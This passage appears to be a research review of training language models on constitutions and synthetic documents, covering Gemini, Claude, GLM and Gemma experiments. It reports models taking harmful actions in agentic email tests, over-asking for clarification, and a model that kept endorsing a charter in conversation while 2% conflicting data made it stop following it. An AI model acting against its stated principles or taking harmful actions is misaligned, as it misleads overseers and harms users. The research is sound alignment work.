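Google DeepMind's interpretability team adapted Li and colleagues' method for Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model. They generated documents, such as Reddit threads, emails and research papers, in which Gemini had certain positive traits, and conversations in which the assistant showed those traits. In one test, the model played a therapist whose client tried to get it to confirm delusions.

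Training on the conversations improved results on all four safety tests. Training on the documents improved results on most of them, often adding to the gain from the conversations, with little loss of capability. But the team worked for many weeks before getting positive results from documents. Early versions of the model could list the desired traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation.

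The team began with a short list of traits, which led the model writing the documents to force them into situations where they didn't belong. The version that worked best also explained how to trade traits off against each other and when not to follow them. The team suspects that this broader context helped, but didn't test it separately. This version kept the specific traits in the text, whereas Kundu and colleagues tried replacing specific principles with general ones when training with AI feedback.

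Too many examples of a trait can teach a model to show it everywhere. In an early set of conversations, the assistant asked for clarification whenever a request was unclear. Each example was reasonable, but the model trained on them asked for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?". A constitution that describes when to ask questions can still produce this fault if the training data contain no cases where asking is unnecessary.

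For each document, the team planned which trait it would show, what Gemini would do and why that action showed the trait. Kutasov and colleagues also found that reasons helped, though they put them in example answers. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on situations similar to their tests, using only answers in which the model behaved well, which lowered its rate of harmful actions from 22% to 15%. When the answers also explained the ethical considerations, the rate fell to about 3%.

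Kutasov and colleagues tried several framings for the documents, including what Anthropic wants Claude to be like, how Claude tends to behave and what Claude prefers. They also turned each set of documents into conversations with much the same content. With every framing, the model learned facts about the constitution better from the documents than from the conversations. The advantage was smaller on open-ended questions, where the model had to apply the constitution. Format may therefore affect a model's knowledge more than its behavior.

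Baines and colleagues compared training on descriptions of a rule with training on examples of it. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns ships' crews to trading runs, either by following a charter about fair allocation or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained models on documents about the whole charter, then fine-tuned them on examples of only five of its seven rules. The documents raised compliance with the other two rules from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air (about 110 billion parameters) and from 26% to 37% in a Gemma model (27 billion parameters). These gains shrank when descriptions of those two rules replaced the documents that showed a clerk following them.

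### Statements and procedures

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) reports that phrasing had a measurable effect. The researchers wanted models to be cautious with money, but not too cautious. For instance, a model should prefer a certain $40 to a 50% chance of $100, but a 75% chance of $600 to a certain $5.

The 12 constitutions varied in three ways. Traits were written either as statements, such as "I am risk-averse", or as procedures to follow when a decision involved resources. Each constitution also had zero, two or four worked examples, and either included or omitted a set of calculated values. This gives six pairs that differ only in whether they use statements or procedures.

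Each model wrote answers to open-ended questions. A frozen copy of the same model, with the constitution in its prompt, calculated its own probability of writing each token of those answers. Training then moved the first model's probabilities towards the copy's. This method used no judge and didn't train the models on documents.

Statements led to more of the intended choices than procedures in all four models tested, and the effect was especially large in the 31-billion-parameter Gemma model. More worked examples usually made the results worse. The amount of training and the choice of model mattered more than most details of the text.

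This is closer to a paraphrase test than the experiments on reasons are, and using six pairs makes the result less dependent on any one constitution. But stating a preference doesn't mean quite the same thing as giving a procedure for acting on it. The method may also be unusually sensitive to wording, because the copy has the exact text in its prompt whenever it evaluates an answer.

### When later training disagrees

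A small amount of conflicting data can override the documents. In one version of Baines and colleagues' trading world, GLM-4.5-Air trained first on documents about the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers changed 164 of the examples (2%) to favour the cheapest crew over the charter's choice, the rate fell to 13%. In conversation, the model still described and endorsed the charter about as much as before.

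The documents gave more protection on the email test. When 2% of the conversations contradicted the spec, Qwen2.5-32B took harmful actions 31% of the time with the documents and 65% without them. When 20% contradicted it, the rate with the documents was 67%, about the same as before any of this training.

Reinforcement learning can also weaken what a model learned from the documents. Baines and colleagues replaced the ambiguous examples in their trading world with rewards for correct assignments. Trained this way, a Gemma model that answered without reasoning followed the charter only 8 points more often than a control, compared with 34 points when the same model learned from examples. The rewards never contradicted the charter, because both motives still led to the same choice.

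By contrast, Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at preventing harm, which rewarded behaviour that the documents also described. In Khursheed and colleagues' experiment, the rewards encouraged behaviour that went against the constitution. Adding a judge that rewarded the models for following the constitution on other prompts only slowed the change, and after 120 steps the models still gave harmful answers to 65% of the rewritten requests.
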